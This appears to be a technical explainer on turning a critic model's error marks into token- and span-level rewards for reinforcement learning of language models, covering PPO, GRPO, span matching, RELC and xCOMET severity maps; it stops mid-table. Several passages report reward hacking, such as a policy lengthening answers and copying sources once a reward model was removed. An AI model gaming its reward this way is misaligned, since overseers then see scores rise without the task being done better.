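# Turning a critic's error marks into token- and span-level rewards

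## From one score per answer to penalties on marked words

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers to prompts. A scoring procedure rates the answers, and an update makes the better-rated ones more likely. Usually each answer gets one score, whatever its length. A financial summary with forty correct statements and one wrong figure then gets a low score, and the update lowers the probability of the correct statements along with the wrong figure. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using a second model to mark the faulty words and applying the penalty to those words. They have used this method for translation, summarization, factual writing, mathematical reasoning, code and software agents.

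The *policy* is the model being trained. It writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments of words. A *span* is a run of consecutive tokens, from one word to several sentences. The *critic* is a second model that reads the policy's output and marks the errors in it. Reinforcement learning textbooks instead use "critic" for a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given point in the output. Some systems contain both, but "critic" below always means the error-marking model. A *sequence-level reward* is one number for the whole output, a *token-level reward* is a separate number for each token, and a *span-level reward* gives all tokens in a span the same number. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward.

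### How a reward changes the policy

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the policy-gradient chapter of an online textbook, reduces the update to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt and every token before $a_t$. The gradient is the direction that makes the token more likely, and credit assignment means choosing its weight, $\Psi_t$. A positive weight raises the token's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a token with zero weight contributes nothing.

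The simplest choice is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a token to the end of the output:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less; at $\gamma = 1$ the return is undiscounted. Returns are noisy because they depend on what the policy writes later. Most algorithms therefore weight each token by its *advantage*, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, which is the expected return after choosing the token minus the expected return before choosing it. $V$ is the value function.

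*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) was the standard algorithm in the early years of training on human preferences. It usually trains a value function next to the policy and computes advantages by *generalized advantage estimation*, working back from the last token, whose advantage is just its own $\delta$:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t - V(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

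Each $\delta$ is the reward at a token plus the prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later $\delta$ values count towards an earlier token's advantage. PPO then limits how far one round of updates can move any token's probability. It maximizes $\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is negative, PPO stops pushing the token's probability down once it has dropped to 80 percent of its old value.

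*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value function, which saves the memory of a whole extra model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, in many versions divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers. Two contain an error and score −1, and the two clean ones score 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized scores are +1 for the clean answers and −1 for the faulty ones. Every token in an answer gets that answer's normalized score. If all four answers contain an error, they all score the same and the group yields no signal.

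### One wrong figure under three schemes

In the example sentence "Revenue fell 11.4 percent in 2024", only "11.4" is wrong, and each word counts as one token. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same sentence to illustrate a method against unsupported statements. The table gives the weight on each token's update when no *baseline*, or expected reward, has been subtracted from the reward.

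| Token | (a) One score of −1 for the sentence | (b) Reward of −1 at "11.4", undiscounted return | (c) Advantage of −1 written on "11.4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| fell | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 11.4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| percent | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| in | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Scheme (a) penalizes "Revenue" as heavily as "11.4". It can still work with a baseline and enough answers, because correct words turn up in both good and bad answers, so their rewards and penalties roughly cancel, while the wrong figure turns up only in bad ones. But it may take many answers for the noise to average out. Errors are often a tiny part of the text. On a financial question-answering benchmark, Li and colleagues found that unsupported tokens made up 2.77 percent of an average response. The problem is worse in long tasks. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning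 to Agentic* (2026), cites a software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. There, one bad tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of sensible actions after it. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that when several rewards apply at once, credit from the others can outweigh the thinly spread penalty for an error.

Scheme (b) differs from (a) only in where the reward is placed. Scheme (a) in effect places the −1 on the last token, and the undiscounted return carries it back to every earlier token. Scheme (b) places it on "11.4", so only the words after the error avoid the penalty. How much this helps depends on word order. If the policy had written "In 2024 revenue fell by 11.4 percent", only "percent" would avoid it.

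"Revenue" and "fell" keep their −1 because a return counts all the rewards that follow a choice. It does so because an early choice can cause a later error. But a single answer doesn't show whether a word led to the error or merely came before it.

A value function can help keep the blame on the wrong figure. Suppose the policy gets this figure wrong half the time and the value function predicts this accurately. Its prediction is then −0.5 before the figure and 0 after it. "Revenue" and "fell" don't change the prediction, so their $\delta$ is 0. At "11.4" the reward is −1 and the prediction moves from −0.5 to 0, so $\delta = -1 + 0 - (-0.5) = -0.5$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, only "11.4" is penalized. With $\lambda = 0.95$, "fell" also gets −0.475 and "Revenue" about −0.45, and with $\lambda = 1$ all three words get −0.5. Even then, the penalties on "Revenue" and "fell" largely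 cancel out, because both words get +0.5 in the half of the answers where the figure is right. This assumes a value function that predicts well, and Zhang regards training one for long texts as notoriously hard.

Scheme (c) sets each token's weight directly, without computing a return. This is equivalent to (b) with a discount factor of 0, where each token's return is just its own reward. Correct words are not penalized for errors that come after them. The scheme also needs no trained value function, so it fits GRPO-style training well.

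However, (c) can miss a word that leads to an error. In "Revenue fell by 11.4 percent", the policy almost has to give an amount once it has written "by". If it is unlikely to get the amount right, "by" may be the word that training most needs to discourage, but (c) gives it a weight of 0. Under (b), with a decent value function, the predicted return drops at "by", so that word receives part of the penalty. More generally, undiscounted returns push the policy, on average, towards higher expected total reward, while a hand-written advantage is not guaranteed to do so.

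None of the three schemes supplies the correct figure. Making "11.4" less likely raises the combined probability of everything else the policy could have written there, including other wrong numbers.

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts marks into token rewards of +1 for good spans and −1 for poor ones, then uses these with a value function and PPO. Li and colleagues instead assign advantages to the tokens. In an appendix, they sketch how the same marks could become PPO rewards, but they have not tried it, so their work does not show which method makes better use of a given set of marks.

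*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, keeping GRPO's single advantage but multiplying it by a factor that varies by token. When the advantage is negative, the factor is 3.0 for tokens in the quoted passage, 1.5 for tokens in supporting context and 1.0 for everything else. With an advantage of −1, "11.4" would get −3 and "Revenue" would get −1, so the correct words still receive a third of the penalty for the error.

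### From a quoted phrase to tokens

A language-model critic writes text, but the update requires token positions. Wang and colleagues get from one to the other in three steps. The annotating model copies the faulty phrase, here "11.4", exactly as it appears in the answer. A program searches the answer for that string and records where it starts and ends, in this case characters 13 to 16, counting from 0. The program then looks up which of the policy's tokens cover those characters. It uses character positions because the critic and policy often split text into tokens differently, so token positions from one can't be applied to the other.

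Tokens do not follow word boundaries as neatly as in the table. A policy might write the figure as three tokens, " 11", "." and "4", the first of which includes the space before the number and so begins one character too early. Li and colleagues count any token that overlaps the marked interval. Wang and colleagues give zero reward wherever the boundaries don't line up, which loses a little signal but avoids penalizing neighboring text. The policy may also have generated the answer as a different sequence of tokens from the one its tokenizer gives when it encodes the finished text. Li and colleagues test for this, and where the two sequences differ, they decode the original tokens piece by piece to rebuild the map between tokens and characters.

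When a word is split into several pieces, the penalty for each piece must also be decided. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) gives every piece of a word the same reward, so the marks land on the same words even if the translator and the error detector tokenize differently. However, the number of pieces still affects the size of the penalty under returns, which add up the rewards of later tokens. If " 11", "." and "4" each get −1, the undiscounted return at "Revenue" is −3. A long marked phrase therefore penalizes the words before it more than a short one does, even when the two errors are equally bad. Assigning advantages directly avoids this particular effect.

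Sometimes the quote is not in the answer because the critic has paraphrased or tidied it. Wang and colleagues remove such quotes from their annotations, which affected 0.93 percent of spans on a code dataset, 1.30 percent on summaries and 2.47 percent on open-ended questions. When an exact search fails, Li and colleagues search again ignoring Markdown symbols, then ignoring white space, then ignoring both along with differences in punctuation. If they still cannot isolate the wrong part of a claim, they penalize the whole claim. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025), which deals with picking passages out of documents, uses a looser rule. It accepts a match when the number of changed tokens is at most 15 percent of the quote's length and no more than 10 tokens. Among several candidates it takes the closest, then the earliest, and it discards a quote without any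 match. This rule is generous for a long sentence, but for "11.4" it amounts to exact search, since 15 percent of three or four tokens is less than one token.

The fallback determines which kind of mistake reaches the policy. Dropping a quote creates a *missed error*, faulty text that goes unpenalized. Penalizing the whole claim puts blame on "Revenue" and "2024" again. Matching the wrong place is worse than either, because it penalizes correct text and leaves the error unpenalized. This can happen even when the quote is perfect. If "11.4" appears twice in a report, once correctly as a profit margin and once wrongly as the fall in revenue, a search that takes the earliest match may penalize the profit margin. A critic that quotes a few words around the figure makes this less likely, but the mark is then wider.

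### Human marks, then model marks

The first marks came from people. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid workers to read answers to factual questions and highlight irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable facts. Workers also noted missing information, which applied to the whole answer because it had no specific location. Two workers annotated the same 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false fact. The researchers therefore used whole sentences for facts and parts of sentences for relevance, instead of exact spans.

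They trained one model per error type on these labels. The models for facts and relevance are critics in the full sense, since they read a new answer and mark each segment as faulty (−1) or clean (+1); the third gives a completeness score for the whole answer. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\, d_t$$

The index $k$ runs over error types and $j$ over segments, $w_k$ is the weight of error type $k$, and the indicator equals 1 only at the last token of a segment. The final term, scaled by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the starting model. Here $d_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model. For "Revenue fell 11.4 percent in 2024", the factual penalty would be applied at "2024", the end of the sentence. In a longer answer, this avoids penalizing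 the sentences that follow, but it does not single out "11.4".

With PPO, 81.6 percent of sentences in the resulting answers passed the factual model, against 78.1 percent after training on ordinary preference scores and 74.9 percent before any reinforcement learning. The same model supplied rewards during training, so the human comparison deserves more weight. People preferred the new answers overall in 30.5 percent of cases, preferred the preference-trained ones in 24.5 percent, and called the rest ties. The factual model was only 77.8 percent accurate on its own task, but training against it still helped. The three reward models also counterbalanced one another. When the researchers removed the relevance model, average answer length rose from about 102 to 179 and the policy began copying its source passages, an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without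 doing the task better.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of location more cleanly. They trained GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score. One version received the score for the whole text at the end. The other received, after each sentence, the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. When these differences are added, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the single score up to a constant (*potential-based shaping*, a way of adding rewards without changing which policy is best, relies on the same cancellation). The two versions reward nearly the same thing and differ mainly in when the reward arrives. Measured toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single score. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent and reduced toxicity in fewer training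 steps. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about long answers.

Work on mathematics developed a similar method, *process reward models*, which score the steps of a solution and not only its final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines such a model as a distribution $r_\theta(c_t \mid x, y_{1:t})$, where $x$ is the problem, $y_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, and $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained their model on each solution only up to its first wrong step, which made the comparison with training on final answers more straightforward and kept the labeling cost of the two similar. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also stops there, because after the first mistake it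 can become unclear what "correct" means for a step. When Lightman and colleagues used their model to pick the best of many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of a set of competition problems, clearly ahead of a model trained on final answers alone. They did not use these scores to train the model that writes the solutions, so their result shows that step labels produce a better judge, but not whether that judge produces a better policy.

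Human marks were so expensive that researchers turned to models to produce them. Lightman and colleagues already used their largest model to label data for smaller ones, because they could not afford enough human labeling for their comparisons. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert labeling of every step prohibitively expensive at scale. Wu and colleagues paid 1.65 dollars per annotated answer and ended by asking whether a model like GPT-4 could do the job. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to mark phrases, using no human marks beyond a few worked examples. In *Text2Grad*, Wang and colleagues paid between 0.16 and 0.36 cents per answer for annotation with GPT-4o, several hundred times less than Wu and colleagues paid, though the tasks differ.

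Checks on the quality of machine-generated labels tend to be small. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to search for documents and reason over them, using step labels from the language model QwQ-32B. The same team that built the system checked the labels by annotating 50 of these runs by hand, and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84 percent of steps.

### Other ways to find the responsible words

Critics are one of several approaches to the credit-assignment problem. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 through July 2026 and sorts them by the size of the unit that gets credit (a token, a segment, a step or turn, or a whole agent in a team) and by how the method computes that credit. Zhang counts process reward models as credit assignment because they split a judgment of the whole into judgments of its parts.

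Several alternatives assign credit or blame without judging whether a word is wrong. Monte Carlo methods score sampled continuations. In the example, one could stop after "fell", have the policy finish the sentence eight times and score the results, then do the same after "11.4". The drop in the average score is the blame assigned to "11.4". This needs no critic, but the number of extra continuations grows with the number of positions tested. Temporal-difference methods train a value function to predict that average score. Game-theoretic methods compute a segment's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders in which the segments could join the answer, which takes $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ segments unless it is approximated. Information-theoretic methods credit a turn by how much it raises the estimated probability of success.

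*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, which appeared after the survey's cut-off, uses a language model's own predictions to estimate which tokens are relevant to a reward. It runs the model over a finished response twice, with and without the information behind the reward, such as a database error message, and gives more of that reward's advantage to the tokens whose predictions change most. In its example, a database query refers to a table, "telefone", that does not exist.

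Error-marking critics belong to the family Zhang calls "LLM-as-Critic", in which a language model reads the text and judges its parts. Zhang finds no direct counterpart in older reinforcement learning. Zhang's survey lists neither *Text2Grad* nor the method of Cao and colleagues, so its count for this family is low.

Zhang's main reservation about critics concerns what a mark means. For a unit $u$, such as a token or a step, the survey defines credit as a comparison:

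$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}\left(R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'})\right)$$

Here $R$ is the final reward, $a$ is what the policy wrote, $a'$ is a stated alternative, and both versions continue from the same point under the same conditions. A critic marks "11.4" by comparing the figure with the facts, without replacing it and measuring the change in the final score. The critic's mark and the measured change often agree, and for a plain factual error they should. They can differ when the critic flags something harmless, or when the harm began earlier, as with "by". Zhang therefore treats a critic's scores as proxies until someone checks them against actual replacements or continuations. This check is practical on a sample of answers even where it would be impractical on every token.

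## A prompted critic that marks phrases

A critic can be as simple as a general-purpose language model with a carefully written prompt. In *DRLC*, a draft of the paper later titled *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) tried such a critic on continuing text in a positive tone, continuing text without toxic language, and summarizing Reddit posts. The method, which the later version calls RELC, was among the first to feed a language model's marks into reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 criticized GPT-2 large, already an old model. In a second setting, Llama 2 7B criticized its own output. Training changed only the policy and left the critic frozen.

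### From phrases to rewards

The critic's prompt contains a description of the task, step-by-step instructions, three worked examples and the output to judge. For the sentiment task, the critic lists the phrases that sound positive and those that sound negative, keeping each as short as it can. For the other two tasks it lists only faults. A program then gives each token in a good phrase a mark of +1, each token in a bad phrase −1, and everything else 0. The reward at token $t$ combines this mark with the ordinary score for the whole output:

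$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{ex}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{in}}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{ex}}$ is the sequence-level score, which applies only to the last token and is 0 elsewhere, and $r_t^{\text{in}}$ is the critic's mark. *DRLC* sets $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.2 for all three tasks, so one mark counts a fifth as much as one point of the overall score. PPO trains on the combined reward without discounting.

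One worked example in the sentiment prompt is the sentence "I didn't enjoy the book because the story was quite boring", with "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring" as the negative phrases. Suppose the policy had written it and the sentiment classifier had scored it −2, the score in the paper's own illustration of the method. With these weights and one token per word, the rewards and returns are:

| Words | Critic's mark | Reward | Return |
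|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| didn't | −1 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| enjoy | −1 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| the book because the story was | 0 | 0 | −2.4 (each word) |
| quite | −1 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| boring | −1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

On their own, these returns assign blame backwards, since "I" gets one of the harshest penalties and "boring" the mildest. RELC therefore relies heavily on PPO's value function to shift the blame to the right tokens. The marks should also make the value function easier to train, because part of the reward now arrives at the phrase it applies to. Some later systems don't use a value function. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, combines a critic's verdicts with the correctness of the final answer to compute the token-level advantages in GRPO.

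Adding marks to the score also changes the policy's training objective. In the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, the sentence rewards added up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, whereas RELC adds its marks on top of the score. A 20-token continuation made up entirely of praise could receive 4 extra points, so training encourages more positive phrases than the classifier's score alone would. The share of distinct word pairs in RELC's continuations was 0.76, against 0.80 for PPO and 0.85 for the untrained model. Piling up praise would lower this share, but the drop could have other causes.

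The marks are crude. In the toxicity prompt, one worked example has a taxi driver "yelling: 'I'm going to kill you!'", and Cao and colleagues mark both "kill you!" and "yelling". The second is arguably a false mark, since the word only reports how the man spoke. Another example claims that women are not cut out for physics. It contains no offensive word, and the marks fall on "even bother with" and "just not cut out for it", which would be harmless in most other sentences. The critic also cannot mark one phrase as worse than another, so a threat and a mild insult both get −1 per token.

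### Sentiment and toxicity

The sentiment test used 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2 large's continuations were negative. Each trained model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and a classifier counted the positive ones. The toxicity test used 10,000 harmless-looking prompts and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The table shows the change from PPO to RELC in both versions of the paper, along with the results for summaries and self-critique.

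| Measure | *DRLC* | *Beyond Sparse Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts, GPT-2 large | 43.1% → 59.5% | 43.1% → 59.1% |
| Chance of a toxic continuation, GPT-2 large | 4.4% → 0.7% | 4.4% → 0.7% |
| Chance of a toxic continuation, Llama 2 with self-critique | 10.2% → 3.9% | 12.5% → 3.7% |
| Preference score of summaries | 3.25 → 3.87 | 3.25 → 3.88 |
| ROUGE-L of summaries (overlap with a human summary) | 22.1 → 19.5 | 22.1 → 20.2 |

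The sentiment gain comes almost entirely from the hard prompts. On 5,000 neutral prompts, 94.1 percent of PPO's continuations were already positive, and the draft reports 95.6 percent with the critic. In both tasks, RELC's continuations were more predictable than PPO's under a larger GPT-2 model, which is a rough sign that the text stayed fluent.

These differences are large, but the PPO figures for GPT-2 don't come from a matched experiment. Cao and colleagues took them from an earlier paper on unlearning unwanted behavior, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). For sentiment, Lu and colleagues trained their PPO model on web text like the test prompts, and used the same classifier to supply the training reward and later to count the positive continuations. RELC was trained on the openings of film reviews, with a different classifier. Both differences should favor PPO, so the result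 is, if anything, more impressive than it looks. But the two training runs were built separately and differ in many settings, so no one can tell how much of the 16-point difference is due to the critic.

The mismatch could favor RELC on toxicity, because its training prompts excluded the milder ones and so were more likely to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective is also an online service that Google can change, and Lu and colleagues note that their scores reflect the version running between January and May 2022. If Google changed it before the RELC experiments, the same text could have received different scores.

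The learning curves are better evidence because for these, Cao and colleagues trained PPO with and without the critic in the same setup. With the critic, toxicity fell faster for the same number of samples, and in the sentiment task, the policy learned faster and ended at a higher reward.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* also compares RELC with the sentence-level rewards of Wu and colleagues. Average maximum toxicity was 0.081 with their method and 0.050 with RELC. These numbers are much lower than others in the RELC papers, such as RELC's 0.133 in the main toxicity test, partly because Wu and colleagues took the worst of four continuations per prompt, which is usually milder than the worst of 25. RELC's lower toxicity could come from marking phrases, which locates toxicity more precisely than scoring sentences, or from adding GPT-3.5 as a second judge, since the sentence-level rewards came from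 Perspective alone.

### The policy as its own critic

GPT-3.5 was far more capable than GPT-2 large, and Cao and colleagues describe the critic as distilling its knowledge into the policy, which would make RELC mainly a way of copying a stronger model's judgment. The self-critique experiments removed the stronger model by using Llama 2 7B Chat as both policy and critic. The researchers trained the policy through a small set of added parameters and left the critic unchanged, so the marks came from the model as it was before this training.

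The marks still helped. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, the chance of a toxic continuation was 12.5 percent with PPO and 3.7 percent with self-critique. In the draft, Llama 2 without further training produced a toxic continuation for 17.6 percent of prompts. Telling it to avoid toxic language and showing it some examples reduced this to 7.0 percent, lower than the 10.2 percent with PPO. But the instructed model became repetitive, and its share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Self-critique training brought the toxic share down to 3.9 percent without making the text less varied.

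A model can teach itself to avoid toxic phrases because finding one in a finished sentence is easier than continuing an offensive passage without writing one. Llama 2's chat version had also already been through safety training, and the critic is prompted to look for toxicity, while the policy's bare continuation prompt doesn't mention it. This method works only for errors the critic can recognize. If the model has learned a false date, it will write the date and then fail to mark it as an error.

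Later systems also train the critic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has one model alternate between reasoning steps and critiques of those steps. Because the steps are unlabeled, it rewards the critique only for correctly judging the final answer and relies on that reward to improve the earlier critiques. *RLAC* trains a separate critic together with the policy and uses an external validator to check the faults the critic finds.

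### Better summaries, or a better score

Summarization is the hardest of the three tasks because the critic has to compare the summary with the original post. For this task, Cao and colleagues also rescale the sequence-level score to a ten-point range, include it in the prompt, and instruct the critic to mark fewer segments when the score is high. In their example, the summary "People switched universities and decided to change, why did you decide to switch?" scores 0.4 out of 10, and the critic marks everything after the first three words.

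Showing the critic the score ties its marks to the judgment they are supposed to explain. This is sensible if the score is right. If the scoring model overrates a fluent summary that contains a wrong fact, the high score encourages the critic to search less carefully for errors. A poor score on a good summary encourages it to mark phrases that are correct.

The main result, the preference score, rose from 3.25 with PPO to 3.88 with RELC. The score comes from the reward model that both methods trained against, a 6-billion-parameter model fitted to 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. RELC therefore raises its training reward further than PPO does, but we can't tell from this score whether the summaries are better or only score higher with this particular model.

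Meanwhile ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a human-written summary, allowing gaps, fell from 22.1 to 20.2. It had already fallen under PPO from the 27.0 that the draft gives for the model before reinforcement learning, when the preference score was only 2.34. Every gain in preference score therefore came with a loss of overlap. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that learned to write good summaries in different words. Cao and colleagues favor the second explanation and point to earlier work in which preference scores agreed with human judges better than ROUGE did. That work doesn't settle the question, because a reward model can agree well with people on ordinary summaries and poorly on summaries from a policy trained to maximize its score.

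Human ratings are a more independent check. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* includes a human evaluation of 200 samples that supports the automatic results. Five annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on how much of the content it kept, whether its facts were right, how well it read, and its overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.65 for coherence to 0.74 for factuality. Researchers are usually advised to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is below 0.8. The ratings make pure reward hacking unlikely, but 200 samples are too few to rule out a smaller amount of it.

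In an experiment in the draft's appendix, Cao and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-2 with ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, as the sequence-level reward. Adding the critic's marks brought no significant gain in learning efficiency on ROUGE-1, but it raised the preference score well above PPO's. The preference model played no part in training in this run, so the policy could not have been exploiting it. The critic evidently improved something that the preference model measures and ROUGE-1 misses. This is evidence that the marks are good, but it also means that the critic added its own judgment to the reward as well as dividing the existing score among the words.

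### Random placement and equal compute

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* finds that the gain disappears when the extra rewards are placed at random positions. PPO therefore doesn't benefit just from getting rewards more often, and it matters which words the critic marks. But the critic may also add a judgment of its own, which could help regardless of where the marks fall. A stricter test would add up the critic's marks for each output and put the total on the last token, so that the policy receives the same judgment without the positions. Any advantage RELC still had over this version would have to come from credit assignment.

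The other control accounts for the extra time and compute the critic requires. Plotting learning curves against training steps favors a method whose steps take longer. According to the draft, training with GPT-3.5 took 2.3 times as long as plain PPO on average, and self-critique took twice as long, so PPO could have processed at least twice as many samples in the same time. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* therefore also compares the methods at equal compute, and RELC still performs better. Compute is hard to measure when the critic runs on another company's servers, and some of the extra time was spent waiting because of OpenAI's rate limits. Later studies measure this overhead more carefully.

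Together, the two controls are good evidence that a prompted critic can beat a single score on these tasks. The tasks were easy, though. The sentiment continuations had at most 20 new tokens and the toxicity ones at most 50 in training, so even a single score was spread over few words. Insults and words of praise are also usually explicit, so a critic can often find them without knowing anything about the world. Summaries are harder to judge, and the evidence that a prompted critic helps with them is weaker.

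GPT-2 large also had a lot of room to improve, since before training it produced at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxicity prompts. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain, such as a wrong figure in a fluent report or a bad step in a long proof, are harder for a critic to find. RELC offers little evidence about such errors. If the critic misses one, its tokens get a mark of 0, the same as correct text.

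## Translation errors weighted by severity

RELC's critic gave a threat and a mild insult the same penalty per token. In translation, professional reviewers already highlight faulty words and label each mark by severity, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The field uses MQM to compare translation systems, and years of these marks are public, so researchers can train a critic on them instead of relying on a prompt.

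### How reviewers weigh errors

The usual weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which released annotations for more than 100,000 translated segments. A professional translator reads each segment in its document, highlights up to five errors, and gives each one a severity and a category, such as accuracy or fluency. A major error, meaning a real mistake in translation or grammar, adds 5 points to the segment's score. A minor error, meaning a smaller imperfection, adds 1 point, or only 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A segment too garbled for individual errors to be identified scores 25. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

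To choose a weight for major errors, Freitag and colleagues held the weight of minor errors at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and checked how well each combination ranked translation systems. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. They had no reason to check whether the same weights would make good training rewards. They also dropped the "critical" level found in many MQM schemes because they expected reviewers to disagree about where major ends and critical begins, though later critics restored it.

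The marks' positions are approximate. Annotators following the MQM instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) need only highlight the rough area of an error. They record omissions on a separate marker, and omissions also have no natural place in a token-level reward.

### xCOMET as the critic

*XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) presents a model trained to reproduce these marks. The model reads a translation together with the source text, a human reference translation, or both. One part predicts a score for the whole translation, and another labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Neighboring error tokens form a span, which takes the severity of its worst token. The training data included about a million ratings of whole translations and 176,000 samples with MQM marks, some with artificial critical errors because real ones are rare.

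xCOMET can also turn its marks into a score. With $c$ for the number of errors at each level,

$$e = c_{\text{minor}} + 5\,c_{\text{major}} + 10\,c_{\text{critical}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{25-e}{25}\right)$$

One major and one minor error give $e = 6$ and a score of 0.76. On news translations, these scores from xCOMET-XL, the smaller version with 3.5 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.51 with human judgments. That matches the correlation for COMET-22, an established metric that predicts only a score.

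The marks themselves are much less accurate. Guerreiro and colleagues compared them with human marks character by character using F1, which combines the share of marked text that is faulty with the share of faulty text that gets marked. A perfect critic scores 1. xCOMET-XL averaged 0.27, about the same as a prompted GPT-4. Some of the shortfall must come from the imprecise boundaries of the human marks. Still, xCOMET is better at judging how bad a translation is than at finding the faulty words, which token-level rewards depend on.

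xCOMET does better on blatant errors. When researchers added serious mistakes, such as changed numbers or negations, to translations in which xCOMET had found no errors, xCOMET-XL missed between 0.2 and 9.8 percent of them, depending on the language and the type of mistake.

### From severity labels to rewards

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues used xCOMET-XL as the critic for reinforcement learning in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, first posted in November 2024. A *severity map* assigns a number to each of the four labels, and every token in a marked span gets the number for that span's label.

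They tried two algorithms. The simpler one, REINFORCE, weights the log-probability of a translation by its reward. The sentence-level objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\hat y)\,\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the source text and $\hat y$ the policy's translation. The log-probability of a translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so here every token gets the same weight. The token-level version moves the reward inside the sum:

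$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} R_t\,\log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

As written, each token is weighted by its own reward alone, as in scheme (c) of the earlier example. Token-level PPO instead sums the clipped objective given earlier, $\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_t)$, over the tokens, so each token has its own ratio and advantage, whereas the sentence-level version has one of each for the whole translation. PPO computes the advantages with a value function and a discount factor of 0.99, so the words that led to an error can receive part of its penalty.

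Ramos and colleagues compared five severity maps on English-to-French translation of talks and found that the choice of map mattered a great deal. The table gives each map's values and results. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. COMET22 and COMETKiwi are learned quality metrics, and COMETKiwi needs no reference.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | BLEU | COMET22 | COMETKiwi |
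|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | – | – | 45.63 | 86.01 | 71.78 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 45.68 | 85.97 | 71.74 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 41.47 | 82.20 | 67.29 |
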